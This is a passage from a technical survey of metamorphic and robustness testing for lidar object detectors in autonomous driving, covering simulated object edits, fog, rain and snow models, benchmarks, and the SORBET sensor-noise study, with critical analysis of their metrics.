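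The tester can compare the system's labels for the new scan with its labels for the source scan, or with human labels edited to match the new scan. semSensFuzz, the image tool by Woodlief and colleagues, edits human labels in this way. Using human labels requires labelled scans but also catches objects that the system gets wrong in both scans. SemanticKITTI has separate classes for moving and stationary cars. A car inserted into a single scan is neither, so the test should accept either label.

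Point labels don't show where one object ends and the next begins, and near objects have far more points than distant ones. With the lidar from the earlier example, a pedestrian 40 metres away returns about 20 points and a car 10 metres away more than 1,000. Under semSensFuzz's rule, a test fails if the share of correct labels drops by one percentage point, which is 1,000 points in a scan of 100,000. A system could therefore mislabel 49 such pedestrians and still pass. Calculating the share of correct labels separately for each object avoids this.

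Christian and colleagues found errors that could have had real consequences if the systems had been deployed, and they describe the rate of false positives as low. This is a clear improvement on semSensFuzz, which produced many false alarms. The rate may be lower partly because a scan has no lighting or colours to mismatch, and a program can check geometric conditions such as whether the car touches the ground. But it may also look lower because people are less practised at judging point clouds than photographs. They are much more likely to notice that a car pasted into a photograph is lit from the wrong side than that a car in a scan has twice as many rows of points as it should.

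*Artifact* (2023), which accompanies the paper, provides the testing tool and versions of all five systems, so other researchers can check the results.

### 181,547 inconsistent behaviours

*MetaLiDAR* (2024) tests detectors that draw boxes. It uses three relations, for inserting an object, deleting one, and applying an affine change to one, such as shifting, turning or resizing it. In the notation used for MetaOD, with A for the affine change, relations of this kind are:

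| Edit to object o | Required output |
|---|---|
| Insertion | D(x ⊕ o) ∖ {b_o} = D(x) |
| Deletion | D(x ⊖ o) = D(x) ∖ {b_o} |
| Affine change | D(T(x)) = (D(x) ∖ {b_o}) ∪ {A(b_o)} |

The insertion relation checks only the other objects in the scan, while the deletion and affine relations also check the edited object. After a deletion, the detector should no longer report the car. After an affine change, it should find the car in its new place if it found the car before the change. An earlier tool, *LiRTest* (2022), also used affine changes and simulated weather.

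*MetaLiDAR* reports 181,547 inconsistent behaviours across five detectors. The failure rate depends on the number of comparisons: it would be 91% in 200,000 comparisons and 9% in two million. The total also depends on what counts as one inconsistency. If a detector loses ten cars in one scan, a tester could count that as one inconsistency or as ten. If all five detectors lose the same car, they add five to the total, although the tester has found only one difficult scene.

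The matching rule can change the total just as much, especially for 3D boxes, because errors in three directions multiply. Suppose a detector's box for a car measuring 4.5 by 1.8 by 1.5 metres shifts by 20 centimetres in each direction. The original and shifted boxes share 4.3 × 1.6 × 1.3 = 8.9 cubic metres and together cover 15.4, so their IoU is 0.58. This is a violation at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.5. For a pedestrian measuring 0.6 by 0.6 by 1.7 metres, the same shift gives an IoU of 0.24, which is a violation at both thresholds. If the object were 50 metres away, either shift would have little effect on the vehicle's planning.

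A tester who has a rate and a matching rule would still want to know which failures matter. *Safety-Critical Oracles for Metamorphic Testing* (Speth, Trien and colleagues, 2025) proposes prioritizing the safety-critical ones.

*MetaLiDAR* also reports that retraining on edited scans made the detectors significantly more robust. As with MetaOD, some of that gain could come from the detectors adapting to traces of the editing. To rule this out, a tester would have to check the retrained detectors on unedited scans, or on scans edited by a different method.

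### Cars designed to be missed

Chen and colleagues used their insertion method to look for cars that a detector misses. They worked at the robotaxi company Cruise but tested two published designs, PointPillars and SST, rather than Cruise's own detector. They trained both on public data from Waymo, another robotaxi company. Baidu also adopted PointPillars in Apollo 6.0, but trained its own copy.

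SHIFT3D starts with five ordinary car models, including a coupe, an SUV and a convertible, and inserts each into 500 scans. It describes a car's shape with 256 numbers. It calculates how a small change in each number would affect the detector's score for the car, adjusts them all to lower the score, and repeats this for 40 steps. A penalty keeps the shape close to the original so that it still looks like a car. In effect, this tests a relation that MetaOD leaves out, which is that a detector that finds a car should still find it after a modest change in shape.

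The measure of success is the average score for the inserted cars, which equals the area under a curve of the share of cars detected against the score threshold. Averaged over the five models, PointPillars's score fell from 0.75 to 0.46. Random shape changes of the same size lowered it only to 0.71. The detector often failed on low cars. In one scene, a sports car's score fell from 0.91 to 0.04 after SHIFT3D gave it a lower chassis and a square front.

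Chen and colleagues required at least 300 points on every inserted car, so a lack of data doesn't explain these misses. The background doesn't explain them either, because scores fell in every part of the scene when they put each altered car into ten other scenes. The real effect may be larger than reported, since they counted a car as detected if any box had its centre within five metres of it, and a box around a real car parked alongside could count.

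In a second experiment, SHIFT3D kept the car's shape but could move it by up to four metres, turn it to face any direction and tilt it by up to 0.1 radians. The average score fell to 0.57, compared with 0.69 for random changes within the same limits. The tilt makes this result less convincing. On a car whose axles are 2.7 metres apart, a forward tilt of 0.1 radians raises one axle 27 centimetres above the other, which is rare on a flat road.

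Both experiments show what a search with full access to the detector can find, but they don't measure how often a detector misses real cars. The shapes are still useful because a developer can look for low cars in recordings and check whether the detector misses those too.

Chen and colleagues also retrained PointPillars briefly on 2,000 scenes with altered cars. Its average score for new altered cars rose from 0.48 to 0.51, while its results on ordinary Waymo scans hardly changed. But its score for unaltered inserted cars rose by almost as much, from 0.75 to 0.77, so most of the gain may have come from learning to recognise inserted cars of any shape.

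## Simulated fog, rain and snow in lidar data

Fog, rain and snow can change every beam in a lidar scan, whereas inserting or removing a car changes only the beams that meet it. Developers have few recordings of such weather to test with. *Sunshine to Rainstorm* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 0.6% of the samples in Waymo's perception data come from rain. Testers therefore take a clear-weather scan, calculate what the lidar would have recorded in fog or rain, and compare the detector's outputs for the two scans.

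### What fog does to a laser pulse

Droplets absorb and scatter a lidar's light on the way to the target and back, which weakens the echo. Some echoes become too weak for the lidar to detect, and their points disappear from the scan. Droplets near the lidar also reflect light back to it, which can create a false point in front of the vehicle.

Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, model the echo of each pulse separately. The power that the lidar receives from range R is

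P(R) = C ∫ P_T(t) H(R − ct/2) dt,

where P_T(t) is the power of the outgoing pulse at time t, c is the speed of light and C is a constant of the sensor. H describes what the light meets on its way:

H(R) = exp(−2αR) × ξ(R)/R² × [β U(R₀ − R) + β₀ δ(R − R₀)].

- α is the attenuation coefficient, which sets how quickly light fades with distance. The 2 is there because the light crosses the fog twice.
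- ξ(R) is the share of the lit area that the receiver can see. It is 0 right in front of the lidar, because the transmitter and receiver sit side by side, and reaches 1 within two metres.
- R₀ is the distance to the solid target, and β₀ is the target's reflectivity.
- β is the backscattering coefficient, which sets how much light the fog sends back.
- U(R₀ − R) is 1 in front of the target and 0 behind it.
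- δ(R − R₀) is a spike at the target and 0 everywhere else.

In clear air, α and β are both 0. Fog multiplies the target's echo by exp(−2αR₀) and adds an echo of its own.

Visibility is the distance over which fog removes 95% of the light, so it equals −ln(0.05)/α, or about 3/α, where α is the fog's attenuation coefficient. With α at 0.06 per metre, visibility is about 50 metres. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so a target 30 metres away returns exp(−2 × 0.06 × 30) = exp(−3.6), or 2.7% of its clear-air signal. In daylight, light travelling from the same target to a driver crosses the fog only once, and about 17% of it gets through.

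The fog's echo has no simple formula, so Hahner and colleagues calculate it numerically in steps of 10 centimetres. If the peak of the fog's echo is lower than the target's, the point stays where it is and only its intensity falls. If the fog's peak is higher, the lidar would have recorded the fog instead of the target, so they move the point to the distance of that peak. They multiply this distance by a random factor between ½ and 2, because otherwise the false points would form a perfect circle around the lidar.

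This explains why, in one recording of real fog, false points appear only on the right side of the road. A hill rises close to the road on the left, and its echoes are stronger than the fog's. The right side is open behind a guardrail, so pulses there travel a long way before hitting anything solid.

The simulation has gaps that matter for testing. It never deletes a point, although real fog makes some echoes too weak to detect. Like SHIFT3D's insertion method, it also can't create points along pulses that went into open sky.

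The third gap is that, for a given fog density, the simulation turns every point beyond a certain distance into a false one, however bright it was. Hahner and colleagues use the same β₀ for every point and calculate the pulse's power from the point's own intensity, so the intensity cancels out when they compare the two peaks. A reflective number plate and a dark coat at the same distance therefore disappear together, whereas in real fog the number plate would stay visible to the lidar for longer.

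### Fitting fog to recordings

Teufel, Volk and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating Realistic Rain, Snow, and Fog Variations*, do delete points. They alter each point at distance d with probability

p(d) = 1 − exp(−εd),

where ε grows as the fog thickens. They delete most of the altered points and move the others close to the lidar. The surviving points keep their positions but lose intensity.

They tuned ε and the other parameters until the simulated scans resembled recordings from a fog chamber. They measured resemblance in two ways. The chamfer distance is the sum of the squared distances from each point in one scan to the nearest point in the other. The second measure compares how many points lie at each distance from the lidar.

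The two fits agree in thick fog. With 50 metres of visibility, they alter 99% and 96% of the points 30 metres away. But with 200 metres of visibility, the chamfer fit alters 74% of the points at that distance and the other fit only 11%. The choice of fit could therefore greatly change the violation rate a tester gets in light fog. Teufel and colleagues saw this in their own results, where the PointPillars detector scored poorly with the chamfer fit even at high visibility.

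### Raindrops, snowflakes and spray

Fog contains about 100 droplets per cubic centimetre, too many to simulate one by one. Rain has about 100,000 times fewer, so Teufel and colleagues place individual drops, up to 6 millimetres in diameter, at random around the lidar. They replace each laser beam with about 100 rays that spread out slightly, and count how many hit a drop.

If more than 15% of a beam's rays hit raindrops, the simulation alters the beam's point. It moves the point to a single drop if that drop accounts for more than 80% of those hits, and otherwise deletes the point. A typical drop 2 millimetres wide can displace a point on its own only within several metres of the lidar, where the beam is still narrow. The simulation also reduces the intensity of the remaining points by 10%, because wet surfaces reflect less light.

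Their snow model works the same way with different thresholds. It alters a point only if more than 60% of the rays hit snowflakes, and it deletes the point only if no single flake accounts for more than a fifth of the hits. Since snow-covered roads reflected about 25% more light in the recordings, the model can brighten the remaining points.

Hahner's later snowfall model is also physically based. An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes it as sampling snow particles in two dimensions, which takes less computation than sampling them in three. But each simulated flake lies in a single laser's plane, so it can't also block the neighbouring laser, as a large real flake near the sensor might.

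Simulations that spread drops evenly through the air leave out the spray from other vehicles. In real rain, a moving car's tyres throw up dense clouds of water that the lidar records as clusters of points. These clusters are more likely than scattered drops to look like an obstacle. Huang and colleagues criticise two earlier simulators for what they omit. LISA generates random raindrops and removes weak returns, but has no dense spray. SPRAY simulates splashes behind vehicles, but doesn't remove weak returns or calculate how brightly the drops reflect.

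Their own simulator, DRET, combines the two. It generates splashes in a game engine, adds random gusts of wind, and matches each drop to a laser beam. It then uses the fog equations of Hahner and colleagues to calculate each drop's intensity, and discards points that would be too weak to register. Huang and colleagues made 10,000 rainy scans with each simulator and compared them with real rainy scans from Waymo. DRET's scans were the closest overall in intensity and number of points, though LISA's came close on some measures. The comparison used averages, so it doesn't show whether the clusters of spray have realistic shapes.

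### Requiring the detections to stay the same

LiRTest applies affine transformations and simulated weather to lidar scans. Guo, Feng and Chen ran it on several 3D detectors and found errors under various driving conditions. Retraining on the generated scans improved the detectors' precision. They also report that LiRTest activated different neurons in the detectors, but this is weak evidence that the test is good, because a scan can activate new neurons without causing an error.

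*CooTest* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to cooperative perception, in which nearby vehicles share lidar data or detections by radio.

They require the detections to stay the same after every change, but found strict equality too demanding because a scene usually has more than one acceptable set of boxes. They therefore compare the outputs by AP, as Wang and Su do.

One study applied three kinds of simulated weather and four kinds of communication fault to V2V4Real, a dataset recorded by cooperating vehicles. Rainfall ranged from 0.1 to 10 millimetres an hour, snowfall from 0.1 to 2.4, and visibility in fog from 200 to 1,000 metres. When six cooperative systems were scored against human labels, their AP fell by an average of 20.6% in rain, 21.7% in snow and 22.3% in fog. Retraining on the generated scenes raised AP by an average of 6.7%.

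Guo and colleagues treat the lower AP as a sign of potential defects in the systems. Some of the drop probably does reflect defects, but weather can also remove the points that a detector needs. Comparing AP allows only for small shifts in the boxes, not for this loss of points.

### When an object's points are gone

The table shows what the 64-beam lidar from the earlier example would record of several objects in fog with 50 metres of visibility. The second column uses the signal model of Hahner and colleagues, and the last two use the fits of Teufel and colleagues.

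| Object | Signal that returns | Points in clear air | Points left (chamfer fit) | Points left (other fit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 10 m | 30% | 1,040 | 226 | 358 |
| Car at 20 m | 9% | 260 | 12 | 31 |
| Car at 40 m | 0.8% | 65 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Pedestrian at 40 m | 0.8% | 20 | 0.04 | 0.3 |

The pedestrian at 40 metres will usually have no points left. A detector is then right to report nothing there, but a relation that requires equal outputs counts this as a violation. A detector that still reported the pedestrian would pass, even with no evidence of one in its input.

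The simplest repair is to count each object's surviving points. The simulators handle points one at a time, so the tester can record which ones stay in place. Let D_k(x) be the source detections that keep at least k of their points. The relation then becomes

D_k(x) ⊆ D(T(x)).

The tester can choose k from clear-weather results. If the detector finds nearly every car that returns 30 points in clear air, it should also find a car that has 30 points left in fog. If it doesn't, the likely causes are the false points, the lower intensities, or which 30 points remain. Some tolerance is still necessary, because *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024) found that removing two points can lower detection performance even in clear weather.

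A tester who can't trace the points can allow a different loss at each range. Guo and colleagues found that weather and communication faults together lowered AP, averaged over their six systems, by 13% for objects within 30 metres, 32% between 30 and 50 metres, and 31% beyond that, so a single limit would be a poor fit. If the tester copied the limits from results like these, the test would accept whatever existing detectors happen to do. It is better to set them by calculating how many objects in each range keep enough points.

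Comparing two densities of fog gives another relation. An object that the detector loses in light fog shouldn't reappear when the fog thickens:

D(T_thick(x)) ⊆ D(T_light(x)).

A comparison between light and thick fog is fair only if the points that survive in thick fog are a subset of those that survive in light fog. If the simulator draws new random numbers for each density, a car can by chance keep more of its points in thick fog than in light fog. The tester can prevent this by giving each point one random number and using it for both densities.

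The tester should also check this relation on individual boxes instead of AP. In tests by Teufel and colleagues, AP for pedestrians sometimes rose slightly as rain got heavier, because the detector still found the same pedestrians but reported fewer false ones. No lost pedestrian reappeared, so the relation held even though AP improved.

Adding weather to a scan also should not make a detector report a car in a place that was empty. This is the reverse subset relation, D(T(x)) ⊆ D(x), and it holds however many points the fog removes. A box that appears only after the weather is added might still be a real car that the detector missed in the clear scan. The clear scan can help rule this out. If its beams passed through the space inside the box and hit something farther away, no solid car was there.

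In simulated weather, the tester also knows which points come from droplets. During training, Huang and colleagues compare the number of rain points with the number of real points in each predicted box and penalise boxes that contain mostly rain points. A tester could use the same ratio to identify boxes caused by the droplets.

In cooperative systems, Guo and colleagues avoid the problem of lost signal by looking for objects that a vehicle detects correctly on its own but that the cooperative system misses. Both detectors use the same foggy scan, so fog on that scan can't explain the difference. Searching for scenes where the two disagreed most revealed more of these errors than picking scenes at random. For the system that shares finished detections, the search found 1,202 errors and random selection found 454. As with MetaOD, the higher count measures how well the search works, not how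 common the errors are.

A detector that reports no objects satisfies both the no-recovery relation and the empty-space relation, so a tester also needs to check the relation on surviving points.

### Simulated weather against real weather

Seeing Through Fog is a dataset recorded in clear and bad weather with the HDL-64E, the lidar that Baidu used for the scans in Zhou and Sun's test. Hahner and colleagues trained five detectors on its clear scans and tested them on 1,847 clear scans, 946 in light fog and 786 in dense fog. They trained the same designs again with simulated fog added to the training scans. The table gives AP for cars at moderate difficulty, with an IoU threshold of 0.5.

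| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Dense fog, after training with simulated fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 77.1 | 70.2 | 46.0 | 47.4 |
| PointRCNN | 76.5 | 71.5 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| SECOND | 75.2 | 70.1 | 43.0 | 44.0 |
| Part-A² | 73.8 | 65.9 | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| PointPillars | 74.6 | 68.5 | 35.2 | 39.1 |

The detectors scored 31 to 39 points lower in dense fog than in clear weather, and training with simulated fog recovered only 1 to 5 of those points. The simulation may leave out whatever confuses the detectors most, or most of the loss may come from objects that no longer return enough points, which training could not fix. The test sets also contain different streets and traffic, so fog may not account for the whole gap.

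A second experiment slightly favours the explanation that too few points return. The HDL-64E can report both the strongest and the last echo of each pulse, and a point that appears in only one of the two is probably noise. Hahner and colleagues removed these points before running the detectors trained on clear weather. AP for cars in dense fog rose by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. If false points were the main problem, removing many of them should have helped more, although the filter can't remove those that appear in both echoes.

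More accurate physics also made only a small difference to training. Detectors trained with an earlier, simpler simulation by the dataset's creators scored 0.4 to 1.1 AP points lower than those trained with the new one in the same test. Results for pedestrians were mixed, and the dense-fog set has only 28 cyclists, too few to say much about how well the detectors find them.

Real rain seems to cause more false detections than missed vehicles. Huang and colleagues tested the detector Voxel-RCNN on sunny and rainy scans from Waymo. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, recall was 84.1% on the sunny scans and 80.0% on the rainy ones, while precision was 44.8% and 32.3%. For every 100 real vehicles, the detector missed about 4 more vehicles and made about 64 more false detections on the rainy scans. The false-detection totals are high in both conditions because they include low-confidence detections that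 a vehicle would normally discard. Again, the sunny and rainy scans show different scenes.

These results make the relation about empty space especially useful for rain, since a false obstacle can cause a vehicle to brake unnecessarily. They also show the risk of choosing the wrong simulator, because a detector could pass every test with evenly scattered drops and still report nonexistent cars in the spray behind a lorry.

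### Weather in robustness benchmarks

Several benchmarks include simulated weather and measure AP on the corrupted scans. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) applies 27 kinds of corruption, at five levels of severity, to KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo data. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) includes fog, snow and wet ground. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* that such benchmarks are needed because there is no large real dataset with varied scenes and levels of severity.

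The results depend heavily on a detector's training data. PointPillars trained on KITTI scored 78.4 for cars on unaltered scans, but only 36.5 in simulated snow and 36.2 in simulated rain. On nuScenes, where it scored much lower even on unaltered scans, its score stayed at about 27.6 in snow and 27.7 in rain. Dong and colleagues think the rainy recordings in nuScenes prepared the detectors for bad weather. The scoring may also contribute, because their KITTI test requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars, while nuScenes accepts any box whose centre is close enough.

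Even the ranking of the three kinds of weather varies. For PointPillars on KITTI, fog was the mildest in this benchmark but the worst in the tests by Teufel and colleagues. Statements such as "fog is worse than rain" therefore mean little unless they specify the simulator and the severity.

The detectors' ranking is more stable. Dong and colleagues simulated fog on KITTI using Hahner and colleagues' method, and both groups tested the same five designs. The table shows what share of its clear-weather AP for cars each design lost.

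| Detector | Loss in simulated fog | Loss in real dense fog |
|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 6% | 40% |
| SECOND | 9% | 43% |
| PointRCNN | 10% | 41% |
| Part-A² | 13% | 48% |
| PointPillars | 18% | 53% |

The simulated losses are far smaller, partly because they average over five severities that include light fog. But the detectors rank in almost the same order, with only SECOND and PointRCNN swapped. Five detectors are too few to show that the rankings generally agree, and each group trained its own copies on different data. Still, the result is encouraging for testers who want to know which of two detectors performs better in fog. Dong and colleagues also report that detectors performed consistently in simulated and real bad weather, though they acknowledge that a gap remains.

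Benchmarks that keep the labels from the clear scan count an object as missed even when the simulated weather has removed all its points, so a perfect detector would score below 100. Comparisons between detectors remain fair because they all lose the same lidar points, but the drop in AP overstates how many mistakes each one makes.

Newer detectors still do worse in real rain. Huang and colleagues tested three detectors on Waymo data, including DSVT, a leading transformer-based design at the time. The best scores were 79.5 in sunshine and 69.3 in rain, on a version of AP that also accounts for heading. Training on DRET's simulated rain, with a second detector trained on sunny data as the teacher, raised the best rain score to 72.3 and left the sunshine score almost unchanged. Dong and colleagues had found that the data augmentation methods they tried hardly helped, but none of those methods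 combined simulated rain with a teacher.

A test of recent camera detectors suggests how to distinguish a detector's weakness from the loss of signal. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) increases simulated fog, rain, snow and four lighting effects step by step, and records the lowest intensity at which each of four detectors, including YOLOv11s, fails. It averages the results over many images.

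A tester could thicken the simulated fog around a car until the detector loses it, then count the lidar points left on the car. If 200 remain, the detector is probably at fault, but if only two remain, the lidar has reached its limit. The tester should continue for several steps after the first failure, because if the detector finds the car again in thicker fog, the first failure was not a true limit.

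## Lidar errors within the sensor's own specification: SORBET

Fog and rain can remove most of the points on a car. A lidar also makes much smaller errors in clear weather, even when it is working properly, and its manufacturer lists their size in the data sheet. A detector should tolerate these errors, since every scan it receives will contain them. Pham, Yang and Yang built a testing tool called SORBET on this idea and presented it at the 2025 ASE conference in *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*. (*Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* is the first version of the same paper, from August 2024.)

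The SORBET paper doesn't call its method a metamorphic test, but the method checks a metamorphic relation. If T changes a scan x by no more than the sensor's normal error, then D(T(x)) should equal D(x), apart from small shifts in the boxes. Most of SORBET's changes affect points on the obstacles themselves, whereas Zhou and Sun added points away from the road.

### Where the numbers come from

SORBET makes four kinds of change. The main one is range error, which moves each point by at most 2 centimetres in total. Pham and colleagues consulted documents that give errors of 2 to 10 centimetres for three common lidars, and chose the smallest because larger errors would presumably do more harm. For the HDL-64E, the type of lidar used to record the KITTI dataset, Apollo's *Installation guide of Velodyne HDL64E-S3* states an accuracy of under 2 centimetres. Velodyne's own data sheet, *HDL-64E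 S3*, says that this holds for at least 80% of the 64 lasers and that the rest are within 5 centimetres.

The data sheets don't give the direction or distribution of the errors, so SORBET tries several assumptions. It draws the noise from a uniform, normal or Laplace distribution and applies it to the whole scan, to the labelled obstacles only, or to the obstacles with all their points moving in the same direction.

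The second change removes one point in 10,000. Ouster's *OS2 Long-Range High-Resolution Imaging Lidar* (2020) lists this as the rate of false positives, which are points reported where there is nothing. SORBET represents them by deleting points instead of adding them. Most of the deleted points are probably real, so this is closer to a test of missing echoes.

The third change imitates a different paint colour. Sequeira, Harlapur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Influence from Variation in Color on LiDAR Sensor*, scanned three cars of different colours and found that the number of points and their intensity varied with colour. Based on that work, Pham and colleagues removed 60% of each obstacle's points, roughly a change from white to black, or added 67%, roughly a change from blue to white. They assume the loss is spread randomly over the surface and is the same for every obstacle,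 including pedestrians. They describe no change to the intensities. A sparse scan of a black car is still correct, so this change is not a sensor error.

The last change is a range error that grows with distance: 2.5 centimetres for obstacles up to 30 metres away, 4 centimetres up to 60 metres, and 8 centimetres beyond that. These figures come from the OS2 data sheet, which lists them as standard deviations for dark surfaces, so if the errors are normally distributed, about a third of real measurements would be further off. However, SORBET applies them to scans from a Velodyne lidar, and a detector that will never be used with an OS2 doesn't necessarily have to tolerate the OS2's errors.

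### Whether real errors look like this

Ouster defines accuracy as the difference between the true distance and the average of 100 measurements of a fixed target, and precision as the scatter of single measurements. Independent noise on each point simulates this scatter. For an OS2 measuring a nearby dark surface, the scatter has a standard deviation of 2.5 centimetres, so SORBET's 2-centimetre limit is mild.

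Accuracy errors behave differently because many points share them. *Camera, LiDAR, and IMU Spatiotemporal Calibration* attributes them to hardware assembly and signal processing. *Non-Repetitive Scanning LiDAR Sensor for Robust 3D Point Cloud Registration* reports that the measured distance to a wall drifted by about 2 centimetres in the first 24 minutes, as the lidar warmed up. In *Vibration Error Compensation of LiDAR Imaging with the Aiding of INS*, another lidar measured every distance 1.2 centimetres too long, and calibration halved the error. A detector should have little trouble with an error like this, because the measured positions of the car and the road around it shift together.

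On the HDL-64E, the size of the error depends on the laser. One row of points on a car could therefore be 2 centimetres in front of the next row in scan after scan. A detector trained on recordings from that lidar has already seen such offsets and may have learned to ignore them. None of SORBET's changes gives each laser its own offset. The closest one moves all of an obstacle's points the same way but leaves the road where it was. A more realistic test would draw one offset for each laser and keep it for the whole recording.

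SORBET can also move a point 2 centimetres sideways, although a range error acts only along the beam. The OS2 data sheet lists an angular error of 0.01 degrees, which shifts a point sideways by 7 millimetres at 40 metres. The recorded scans also already contain the real lidar's errors. If the lidar placed a point 2 centimetres too far away and SORBET moves it 2 centimetres farther, the point is off by 4 centimetres, which exceeds the specification the test is based on.

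### Results for five detectors

Pham and colleagues used 3,769 KITTI scans with almost 20,000 labelled obstacles and made 15 altered versions of each scan. They tested four published detectors and the segmentation network from Apollo 5.5. An obstacle counts as detected if a box overlaps the human label with an IoU of at least 0.7 for a car or 0.5 for a pedestrian or cyclist. The table shows the number of detections that changed as a share of the detections in the original scans. The ranges cover the three noise distributions.

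| Detector | Detected originally | Range error, whole scan | Range error, same direction | 60% of points removed | 67% of points added | Error growing with distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 13,296 | 6.0–9.6% | 2.0–3.4% | 20.8% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| PointRCNN | 13,047 | 13.7–17.5% | 9.2–11.7% | 23.5% | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11,908 | 4.9–6.4% | 4.2–5.9% | 15.0% | 5.2% | 8.6% |
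| TED | 13,064 | 0–3.1% | 1.8–2.0% | 9.8% | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| Apollo | 9,777 | 6.4–6.8% | 4.1% | 20.1% | 4.1% | 6.6% |

The study's two main figures, 17.5% for range error and 23.5% for darker obstacles, both come from PointRCNN, which works on individual points. The other detectors first group the points into cells. In Apollo's grid, a cell is about 23 centimetres wide, so a point that moves 2 centimetres along one axis has only about a 9% chance of landing in a different cell.

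TED was the most stable. Pham and colleagues attribute this to its use of depth information, but in the first version they also note that TED and Voxel R-CNN detect only cars, which are larger than pedestrians and so less affected by small changes.

Pham and colleagues describe the 23.5% as obstacles that PointRCNN no longer detected, but the measure seems to count changes in both directions. Adding points changed 13.2% of PointRCNN's detections and 4.1% of Apollo's, yet they say overall detection improved slightly. Some of the losses after removing points are also legitimate. In the earlier example of a 64-beam lidar, a pedestrian 40 metres away returns about 20 points, and removing 60% of them leaves 8.

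### Detections near a threshold

Many of the changes may be very small. Suppose a car is 1.8 metres wide and the detector's box is the right size but 31 centimetres too far to one side. Its IoU with the label is 1.49/2.11, or 0.71, so the car counts as detected. If the box moves 2 centimetres further, the IoU falls to 0.69 and the car counts as lost. When SORBET moves all the car's points 2 centimetres to the side, a detector whose box moves exactly with them would fail the test in this way, even though it responded correctly to the shift.

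Such cases are probably common, because the average IoU in the original scans was between 0.7 and 0.8, close to the threshold for cars. A confidence cut-off has the same effect on an obstacle whose score barely passes it. A tester could leave out obstacles that were close to either threshold in the source output, or report how much each IoU and score changed.

Pham and colleagues also measure how far the boxes moved, which avoids this problem. When normally distributed noise was added to the whole scan, 4.5% of PointPillars's boxes moved by more than 10 centimetres along at least one axis, as did 19.1% of PointRCNN's and 1.6% of TED's. The largest shift they report for PointPillars was 2.3 metres, which is a real fault whatever the threshold, because no point moved more than 2 centimetres.

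Their claim that detectors typically amplify a 2-centimetre error five to eight times is much weaker. According to the paper's first version, they calculated the median only for boxes that had moved by more than 10 centimetres. Since 10 centimetres is five times the maximum error, the median amplification could not have been lower than five.

### Apollo and the loss of two points

Pham and colleagues claim that removing two points from a scan can noticeably reduce detection. In the first version of the study, removing points from obstacles changed nothing for PointPillars, Voxel R-CNN or TED, but it changed 17 detections for PointRCNN and 245 (2.5%) for Apollo. They explain that PointRCNN and Apollo filter obstacles by a confidence score that combines all the points in a region, so losing one point can push the score below the cut-off. Apollo also discards any candidate with fewer than three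 points, so an obstacle with exactly three is discarded if it loses one.

Variation between runs is another possible cause. PointPillars gave identical results each time it ran on the same scans, but PointRCNN's number of detections differed by four to seven, so Pham and colleagues ran every detector five times. They don't report how much Apollo's output varied, and averaging doesn't solve the problem, because a box that jumps 15 centimetres in a random direction counts as a large shift every time. Their test, like Zhou and Sun's, lacks a control that compares a detector's outputs from repeated runs on the same unaltered scans.

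Apollo's other results suggest that its output varied a lot between runs. After one or two points were removed from each scan, 1,510 of its boxes had moved by more than 10 centimetres. After SORBET moved every point in the scan, the number was only somewhat higher, between 1,864 and 1,924. If the 1,510 shifts are mostly variation between runs, the range error itself shifted only about 3% of Apollo's boxes, not the reported 16%.

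The results for scans with uniform noise on the obstacles only are also odd. PointPillars, Voxel R-CNN and TED showed no changed detections and no large shifts on these scans, although normally distributed noise with the same limit changed hundreds of detections for each. Pham and colleagues' suggestion that detectors also rely on points outside the labelled boxes doesn't explain why the type of noise should matter so much. A mistake in producing the scans would be a simpler explanation. If the noise was never added, Apollo's 379 changed detections on these scans all came from variation between runs, and that is nearly as many as the 387 with normally distributed noise.

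Apollo's result for darker obstacles is better supported, because removing 60% of the points changed 1,967 detections, about eight times as many as removing one or two points did.

### Comparing the noise with real sweeps

Detectors also give inconsistent results on unaltered recordings. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* shows a parked car whose bounding box shook so much from one sweep to the next that the software predicted the car was about to merge into traffic. Sensor noise is one of the causes the paper lists, along with slight changes in the scene and variation within the detector.

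SORBET's results would be easier to interpret alongside a count of how many detections change between real sweeps of the same still scene. Pham and colleagues couldn't calculate this from their data because KITTI's detection scans are not consecutive. A tester could record a row of parked cars from a parked vehicle, run the detector on successive sweeps, and count the changes. Those sweeps would differ almost only in the lidar's own scatter, so if SORBET's noise changes far more detections, it is too harsh. Errors that stay the same from sweep to sweep would not show up in this comparison, so it can check only the independent part of the noise.

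### Retraining on altered scans

Pham and colleagues retrained PointPillars, PointRCNN and Voxel R-CNN on datasets of the original size in which two thirds of the scans were altered. With range error applied to the whole scan, retraining reduced the number of changed detections by 6.7%, 0.8% and 10.6% respectively. These must be relative reductions, because only 6.4% of Voxel R-CNN's detections had changed before retraining. Its rate would have fallen to about 5.7%, a small gain. Retraining hardly changed results on the original scans.

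Retraining on scans with 60% of the obstacle points removed had a larger effect. The detectors found 6.5% to 10.8% more obstacles in such scans, but 4.4% to 5.1% fewer in the original ones. Pham and colleagues attribute the drop to the fixed size of the training set, since every altered scan replaced an original one. Adding the altered scans to the full original set might avoid the drop, but they didn't test this.

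### From shifted boxes to predicted paths

A driving system predicts where an obstacle will go next from its recent positions. To see how detection errors affect this prediction, Pham and colleagues selected typical and extreme values from the shifts they had measured in Apollo's boxes for obstacles within ten metres. They added these shifts to the correct positions of other vehicles, either in every frame or in one frame out of three. They tested Trajectron++, a published prediction model, on 150 scenes from nuScenes, and Apollo's own predictor on one simulated scene in which a car drives in the next lane.

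The table gives the average distance in metres, along the x direction, between the paths predicted with and without the shift for the worst 1% of cases. Pham and colleagues treat x as the direction across the road.

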